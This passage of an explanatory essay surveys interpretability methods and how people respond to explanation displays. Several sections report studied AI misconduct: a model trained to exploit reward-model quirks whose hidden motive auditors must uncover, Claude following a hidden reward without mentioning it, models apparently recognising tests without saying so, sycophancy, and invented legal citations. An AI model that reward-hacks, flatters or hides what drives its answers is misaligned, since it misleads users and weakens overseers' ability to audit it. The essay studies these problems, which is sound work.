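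- Another worked out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" fed a feature for adding such numbers, which fed "the sum ends in 5".
- A path of middling precision ran between them.

The paths met in features for sums ending in 95. The size estimate didn't have to be exact, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table, and there is a neat reason why the model needs them. A single feature adds up a contribution from each number and activates if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that sums to 5. If $p$ and $q$ are the contributions of the left and right numbers, then

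$$[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]$$

If both totals on the left are high enough to activate the feature, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model therefore needs features for narrower combinations of the two numbers before it can get to their sum.

The intervention results mostly matched the graph. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened everything on the last-digit path but left the size path largely intact, and Claude confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9. That explanation doesn't fit the result of suppressing "ends in 9", which was 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path but spared the last digit.

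Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 plus 9" feature active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where Claude had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. These results are much better evidence of a general mechanism than the graph for 36 + 59 alone.

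The researchers also gave Claude the sum in an ordinary chat, where it said it had carried the 1. The graph for this chat contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. Claude's explanation was partly right, since it did combine a 6 and a 9 to get the last digit. But the graph shows that the tens digit came from the estimate of the sum's size, not from a carried 1. A user who saw both the explanation and the graph would learn something they couldn't have learned from the explanation or the correct answer alone.

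Even in arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled a feature. Before they had the plots of all 10,000 sums, they had only examples of text to go on, and they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature. Nobody can make such a plot to check a label like "praise" or "excitement."

### The missing half of attention

Attribution graphs use the original model's attention weights as fixed numbers, so they show what information an attention head moved but can't explain why it attended to those positions.

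Circuit graphs sometimes omit the only interesting part of how a model reached its response. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model looked there because that "Sally" also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Claude picks option B, 1945. The graph traces "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how Claude knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

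Circuit graphs can also fail to show why a model shapes its reply to what the user wants to hear. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a hard calculation along with the user's guess at the answer. The graph showed that Claude worked backwards from the guess, but not why it attended to the guess. The researchers suggest that features related to sycophancy may be involved, but the method could not confirm this.

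In principle, researchers can divide an attention score among features. If each activation is a sum of feature directions $d$, the product of query and key is a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} z_s z_t\, (W_Q d_s)\cdot(W_K d_t)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's fixed tables for computing queries and keys. One pair of features might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The number of pairs is a problem, because 235 active features at each token give up to 55,225 feature pairs for one head and one pair of tokens.

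*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work on attention by Kamath and colleagues (2025), who trace it through interactions between features, and by Shu and colleagues (2026), whose substitutes cover attention as well as MLPs. Draye and colleagues' sparser attention also simplifies the graphs, but only in retrained models.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity helps explain a response. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default in chats, and features for familiar names switch them off. Haiku correctly says that Michael Jordan plays basketball partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph doesn't show them. Researchers found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

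### Graphs made of neurons and automatic summaries

A graph can use the model's own neurons instead of a substitute model. *ADAG* builds its graphs from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so no dictionary has to reconstruct them. It builds on the earlier finding that circuits of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features, although Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on their measures. The influences in the graphs are still approximations, and the calculation blocks any influence through queries and keys, so these graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular tokens.

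The system describes each neuron by which words of the prompt it depends on and which possible next tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups neurons with similar profiles and has language models write the labels. This improves on labelling a neuron from the words around where it activates, because the preceding eight tokens were not enough to explain a neuron's activity except in the first three layers.

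To score a label, a second model uses it to predict the group's profile. On eight groups hand-selected for the Dallas question, predictions from the language model's labels had an average correlation of 0.77 with the groups' real dependence on the prompt, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's labels. For effects on the output, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.65, respectively. The language model had 20 attempts per label and only the best counted, which probably raised its scores.

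Arora and colleagues also switched off the groups that *ADAG* had formed automatically. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered Llama's probability for "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups barely changed the top answers.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to several related prompts. A feature active on "is" in the Dallas question might detect that word or might make the model more likely to say "capital", and testing it on other sentences helps to tell which. Birardi and Paulo tested the groups in Gemma 2 2B by suppressing the features for one state, city and capital and boosting those for another, without freezing attention. This changed the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random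 features. The same method worked on 77.8% of pairs when the answer was a book's author, but only 18.9% when it was a painter's first name. These rates are generous because they count only the best result from several combinations and strengths tried on each pair.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) took the simplest approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They gave GPT-5 mini the label of every feature in a pruned graph and asked it to group the features. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate step 97 times. Boosting that group made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing it made the answer less likely. A small graph cost about 5 cents and a dense one about 60 cents, so a 200-token reply might cost between $10 and $120, if longer prompts didn't make the graphs larger.

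This solves much of the labour problem, at least for simple questions of fact. But the pipeline ignores the arrows and each feature's layer and position when it forms groups. Patel and colleagues also tried it on arithmetic and found the labels too coarse to capture the known structure. A user who asked about 36 + 59 might therefore see boxes such as "numbers" and "addition", which would fit Claude's mistaken account of its method as well as they fit the method it actually used.

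### What a simplified graph leaves out

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making circuit graphs, and anyone can explore full graphs of open models on the website Neuronpedia. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own interface takes time to learn. A lay user is unlikely to get far with thousands of arrows, so in practice they would see a handful of labelled boxes.

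Birardi and Paulo measured how much is lost when the graph for the Dallas question is simplified. Gemma's graph had 1,182 features. The version that people simplified for Neuronpedia kept 21 of them in five boxes, and only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these features. The automatic method put 458 features into eight boxes and raised that share to 53%. Eight boxes are not much harder to read than five, so an automatic summary could give users a more complete picture. However, each box holds an average of 57 features under one short label.

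A box in a circuit graph can contain features that its label doesn't suggest. The box for Michael Jordan in one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They included it because it played the right role on that prompt, which is defensible, but a reader would not guess from the label that it was there. Careless grouping can also put features that raise a word's score together with features that lower it, and a single arrow from such a box would hide that conflict. When Arora and colleagues tried a standard clustering method with 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 0.1% for their own method.

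Shorter paths can also mislead. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", a substitute model with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides a stage where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features appeared to reinforce each other.

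The biggest risk for the café user may be that the graph leaves out "boring" features. Ameisen and colleagues often remove features that are necessary but obvious, such as those that indicate a prompt is about maths. In a chat, the equivalent would be features that indicate a user is talking to an assistant, and these can matter a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to please reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had learned about supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these quirks was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the chat format. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

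So a graph can reveal a habit that training has attached to the chat format itself. In this case the researchers knew what they were looking for, but someone tidying up the café graph could easily delete the "user and assistant" box because it seemed too obvious to mention. The graph would then no longer show where the praise came from.

It is unclear whether ordinary people can read even a simplified graph correctly. None of the three interfaces for lay users in the survey by Huang and colleagues shows one. The automatic summaries above did well when language models judged the labels and when researchers changed the features, but neither test measured what a person would conclude from such a graph.

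### A graph for the café reply

Suppose the provider makes a graph for the word "wonderful". After pruning and grouping, "excited user" points to "praise", which points to "wonderful", and a thinner arrow comes from "details of the business". The provider then suppresses the "excited user" features in the original model, and the probability of "wonderful" drops from 60% to 20%. Suppressing random features of similar strength barely changes the probability.

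These hypothetical results would support the causal claim that, in this reply, the model's representation of the user's excitement made the word "wonderful" more likely. If suppressing "excited user" weakened "praise", and suppressing "praise" also made "wonderful" less likely, the provider could add that the influence ran at least partly through "praise".

However, the user cares about the chatbot's verdict on the plan, and the claim only covers one word. With "wonderful" suppressed, the chatbot might write "fantastic" and still recommend investing the savings. To test the effect on the verdict, the provider would need to let the model finish the reply several times with the features suppressed and check whether it still approved of the plan. The graph also wouldn't show why attention went to the excitement rather than the savings, or whether the model had features for doubting the plan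 that something else inhibited.

The graph also would not show that excitement generally leads this chatbot to give praise. Its attention weights and error nodes are specific to this prompt, and its features may be too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. A calm user with a bad restaurant plan might receive the same praise through a different mechanism. To find out, the provider would need to trace replies to many plans, good and bad, from excited and unexcited users, and repeat the intervention on each.

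## Explanations in words, from the model and from its activations

Most people can read a sentence far more easily than a circuit graph. Suppose the café user sees this sentence: "The user is excited about the café, so an encouraging answer fits best." The chatbot might have written it as part of its reasoning before the reply, or later, when the user asked why it praised the plan. It might also have come from a verbaliser, a model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them. How far the user should trust the sentence depends on which of these it came from.

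| Text on the screen | What the model computes it from | What training mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | The conversation, including the finished reply | Text that satisfies the request |
| Visible reasoning | The prompt and the reasoning so far | Good final answers |
| Verbaliser's description | Recorded activations, often just one | Text that helps rebuild the activation, or correct answers to questions about it |

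None of this training directly rewards a true account of what caused the reply. Only the verbaliser's description counts as a display, because the other two are more of the chatbot's own text.

### What a model can report about itself

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output cannot reflect the process that produced that output. The model generates the explanation by predicting one token after another, just as it generated the original answer. A real account of the mechanism would draw on the activations, parameters or training data that produced the answer, and Sarkar holds that the model has no access to these while it writes. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

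Two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases.

Sarkar's conclusion is a sensible default, but the premise about access is too strong. When a transformer explains an earlier reply in the same chat, its attention heads draw on the activations at the earlier tokens as well as on the words. Those activations can contain intermediate results absent from the text, so the information is partly available, though the model may not use it.

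In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could report a thought implanted in its activations. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to report what it detected. They added a direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations at the user's message. Claude named the implanted word in most trials, and did so only at the point where it had to name the thought. However, the researchers had written the start of Claude's answer, which said it had detected something. With nothing implanted, its most likely answer was "elephant". The experiment shows that a model can report some of what its activations contain, but not that it can tell whether a thought has been implanted.

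Even an accurate report of what the activations contain doesn't show what caused the reply. People also get the reasons for their own choices wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could catch the error only because they had a separate record of the choice. Similarly, researchers discovered that Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was mistaken because they had a graph to compare it with.

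A self-explanation can also be useful without any introspection if it helps the user predict the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this test. Sarkar thinks self-explanations can also prompt users to think critically about the output, and suggests that chatbots attach a disclaimer. Users should treat a self-explanation as a guess to test.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

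Visible reasoning can affect the reply because the model draws on its own earlier words as it writes, whereas a self-explanation comes too late to do so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the strongest word-related directions from Claude's activations while it solved school maths problems. The deletion did much less damage when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, which suggests that the written steps helped Claude reach its answers.

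Some visible reasoning contributes little to the answer, though. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to detect when a model's activations already indicated its final answer. Stopping the reasoning at that point cut up to 68% of the tokens with minimal loss of accuracy. A user who read the rest would be reading an argument for a conclusion the model had already reached.

Visible reasoning can also omit what changed the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models followed a biased hint in the prompt but didn't mention it in their reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward.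 Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it always gave an odd number without the formula. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

If the café chatbot's reasoning mentions the user's excitement, that is some evidence that the excitement affected the response. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the user can conclude very little, especially if the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning.

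### Turning an activation into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built a verbaliser that learns without anyone telling it what an activation means. They call it a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It works like this:

1. The chatbot processes a conversation as usual, and software records its activation at one token, typically about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
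2. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the chatbot, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe the activation. Software inserts the activation into this prompt where the starting numbers for a word would normally go.
3. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
4. A reconstructor, which is another copy of the chatbot cut off after the chosen layer, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation.
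5. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close and adjusts the reconstructor to make it closer.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

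This score does not measure whether the text is readable English. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then used a penalty to keep it close to that style. To get these summaries, they gave Opus the text leading up to each activation, but not the activation itself, and told it to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point.

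Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description. In the couplet that Claude ends with "rabbit", the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's real activation. When they added a large enough multiple of the difference, Claude stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were strange. In the odd-number task, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a change in a random direction. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

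The computation required would limit what a chatbot could show. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 200-token reply would take about 100,000 tokens. A provider would have to describe only a few tokens and might miss the important ones.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the model's input. The description of the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another named a particular chronicle of Korea's Joseon dynasty, but the text was about Korean historical records and didn't mention that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training,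 even as the reconstructions improved.

A sentence can help to rebuild an activation without being true. Suppose the description "The user is excited about a café, and the model is praising the plan" lets the reconstructor rebuild an activation with an error of 0.30. Adding "to please them" lowers the error to 0.29, while adding "because the plan is sound" lowers it to 0.28. Training would then favour the claim that the plan is sound, even if the model was flattering the user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general argument that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it is right about what the activation does.

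Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found partial evidence that true claims in a description help the reconstruction. When they deleted single claims, removing a true one hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. But the pattern was noisy, and false claims on the right topic helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. The team tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

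Rewarding accuracy directly works to some extent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and added a short final stage in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. They also told Opus to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. An NLA trained this way should describe the café user's message more accurately, but the extra training doesn't directly reward accuracy about why the chatbot praised the plan.

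### What a description adds to the conversation

The user can already read the conversation, so a description needs to add something to it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that someone reading activations can outperform someone reading the transcript only when the activations support an account that the text doesn't, such as one involving a secret the model learned in fine-tuning. A trained habit of praising every plan would be another example.

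The best evidence that NLAs can reveal such things comes from tests on the model in the circuit-graph research that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. AI auditors had to find this hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. However, the verbaliser was a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote could have come from what it had learned about the flaws rather than from the activation.

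Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that Qwen3-8B had but couldn't report. They asked it to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the original text under nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions gave Qwen information it had failed to use, but a stronger model could have found much of it in the text.

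Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found several methods that read activations, including NLAs, to be no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This is the most relevant result for the café user, because it means that even a fluent description of the chatbot's activations may not help to show whether the praise would survive if the user sounded calm. Similarly, a blog post by jaisood, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, reports that NLAs can describe an influence on the model without indicating whether it changed the outcome.

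### Asking an activation a question

An NLA writes its explanation without being given a question, so it may never mention flattery. Other verbalisers answer questions about activations. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers. Researchers know the right answers because they planted them in the conversation. In one example, a user tells the assistant to include a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The verbaliser receives an activation from that conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes.

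Karvonen and colleagues train activation oracles on questions and answers too. The oracles perform better if they are first trained to recover the text around an activation. The café user could ask such an oracle, "Is the chatbot trying to please me?"

The question put to an oracle suggests an answer, so a language model can produce a plausible "yes" without using the activation. An NLA that mentions flattery unprompted has had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When they asked one about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better ones are surely possible.

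*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes similar problems. An oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B. It did somewhat better at predicting the next token in a model's reasoning, scoring 0.38 against 0.30 for a language model given only the same text. On questions about politically sensitive topics in China, the oracle answered more readily when it received no activations, so getting an answer does not show that the oracle has read the activation.

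### Candidate words from the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, needs no second language model. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the chatbot more likely to say, either immediately or later. The researchers first compute a table for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

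The fraction measures how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would alter the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over many tokens in 1,000 prompts leaves the typical effect and removes most of what is peculiar to one conversation. To read a new activation $h_\ell$, software computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

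where norm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ holds the model's usual numbers for scoring tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, which works poorly in early layers.

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that Claude used "spider" to work out the answer, and that the swap did not work merely because the "spider"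 direction contained some of the answer "8".

However, a word in the lens doesn't always matter to the task. Researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so a user could not have told from the lens that it affected only one of them.

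A word's absence from the lens isn't conclusive either. Claude can break lines of text at roughly the right width without any number appearing in the lens, yet numbers appear when someone asks how long the lines are. The lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations. They seem to cover much of what Claude can report or reason with deliberately, but a habit may not involve them. If praising plans has become automatic for the café chatbot, "flattery" might never appear in the lens.

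The list also lacks grammar, so "excited", "savings" and "risk" could mean that the model noticed a risk to the savings or that it dismissed one. Concepts without a single-token name may appear in pieces or not at all, and the researchers could not interpret some lists. According to the introduction to the invited commentaries on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one commentator independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller model, so the method may not work equally well on every chatbot.

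### "The model believes"

Anthropic's announcement of NLAs describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". It also reports that NLAs suggested two Claude models "believed they were being tested more often than they let on". The technical paper describes the measurements more carefully, but its summary also uses the word "believed".

The evidence behind this phrase is fairly good. On a test of destructive behaviour in coding, NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 tests the researchers tried. Something in the activations clearly tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, a representation of artificial-looking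 prompts would behave the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that the model's true belief is unobservable, and that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

"Believes" is reasonable shorthand among researchers if it means that a representation tracks some fact and influences behaviour. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" comes close to meeting that standard. Most users will take "believes" to mean more. They may also treat the wording of an NLA description as evidence in itself, although some of that wording comes from the training summaries, in which Opus imagined what a model was "thinking about".

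The Jacobian lens can produce even more suggestive readings. After researchers told Claude not to think about something, "damn" often appeared in the lens output while Claude copied an unrelated sentence. They tentatively read this as Claude registering its failure to avoid the thought, but didn't show that the failure caused the word to appear. A user who saw "damn" on a screen would probably assume the chatbot was annoyed.

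If the caption on the café reply were "The model believes your plan is wonderful", someone might invest their savings because it sounds like a considered judgement about the business. The activation may show only that the model was about to write something approving. A more accurate caption would be "Approval of the plan detected; effect on the reply not tested". If the provider had run an intervention, the caption could give the result in place of "not tested".

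## What people conclude from explanation displays

Even a carefully worded caption can lead the café user to a conclusion it doesn't support. Suppose "Approval of the plan detected; effect on the reply not tested" appears beside the praise. The user might feel they understand the reply, trust the chatbot more, expect the same praise for a calmer message, or go ahead and invest their savings. Each can happen without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

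| Outcome | Usual measure | In the café case |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ratings of one's own understanding | "I see why it praised my plan" |
| Trust | Ratings of willingness to depend on the system | "I'd ask it about money again" |
| Prediction | Correct guesses about the system's other answers | Guessing what a calm message would get |
| Appropriate reliance | How often people accept right answers and wrong ones | Acting on praise only if the plan earned it |

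*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show what people would do.

Few trials have tested displays of a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from written explanations and charts. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation typically describes why its answer is correct, not why the model produced it. A display of internals would try to show why the model produced the answer.

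### Feeling informed

Explanations often make people feel better informed. In a preregistered experiment, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts meant to explain a model's decisions, with and without a description written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The descriptions raised ratings of how well people felt they understood the models by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. Truss and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the models better, so it's unclear whether the higher ratings reflect better understanding.

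Other experiments give reasons to doubt the feeling. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 people judge DeepSeek R1's answers to hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. One group saw R1's visible reasoning, while another saw an argument by a different model, DeepSeek V3, that the answer was right. In 83.0% of cases, people said V3's text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. V3 hadn't solved the problems, so its text could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers.

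People can also rate explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones. When Kim and colleagues showed participants a chatbot's answers with explanations but no sources, participants rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave 81 adults good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying, though not to experts. A picture of "neurons" or "activations" might make a chatbot's reply seem more authoritative in the same way. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the researchers deliberately used irrelevant neuroscience, whereas a reading from a model can be relevant, and an intervention can test whether it is.

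In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues tested explanations with no content. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals and gave either a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and a meal suggestion matters much less than a decision about someone's savings. Still, the result suggests that trials of explanation displays should include a control display that looks right but contains no information about the reply.

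### Trust and agreement

People may trust a model's reasoning mainly because they like its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral scenario with an image, a model's reasoning and its verdict. In some cases the researchers had removed a key step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

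Agreement and trust were closely correlated ($r = 0.82$). Noticing an error had a weaker, negative correlation with trust ($r = -0.45$). Park and colleagues conclude that users often base trust on the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. They are probably right, but the correlation may overstate the link between agreement and trust because people gave the two ratings one after the other on similar scales. People who dislike a verdict may also search harder for errors. Flaws did reduce trust somewhat, with the average falling from 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning to 2.22 for reasoning that contained invented details.

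Only 39.4% of people noticed a missing step, compared with 69.0% who noticed a contradiction and 66.3% who noticed something invented. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error. Confident wording made people less likely to detect errors but barely changed their trust.

This is worrying for displays of internals, which always leave out most of the computation. Park's participants could compare the reasoning with the scenario, but someone looking at a pruned circuit graph has nothing to compare it with and would probably miss even more.

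Trust can also change without a visible change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches a model's claims about research papers with evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface ($d = 0.44$), but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. In the first Neural Transparency trial, trust rose while people's confidence in predicting the chatbot did not. Karny and colleagues interpret this to mean that the open procedure built trust without giving people a false sense of control. But it's hard to see why people should trust a chatbot more if they can't predict it any better.

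Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that people's trust in responses did not always match the responses' quality. Showing sources increased trust on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources on subjective questions, and "Is my café a good idea?" is at least partly subjective.

### Predicting the next answer

Asking people to predict the model's output is the best of these measures for an explanation of what caused a reply, because it also tests whether the explanation is faithful. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed input.

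In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to guess its answers to related ones, first without GPT-4's explanations and then with them. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, because the explanations always came in the second phase, but practice would have helped accuracy too.

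The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on the new answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader took this as a clue to how GPT-4 would judge police officers. In a display, "excited user" is the same kind of detail unless the user also learns how much the reply depends on it.

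*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations improved predictions about a model's summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the readers were five AI models. Ordinary self-explanations from two Qwen models didn't help these readers predict Qwen's behaviour. Training Qwen to explain itself better helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. People might react differently, but nothing in Hong and Roth's results suggests they would do much better.

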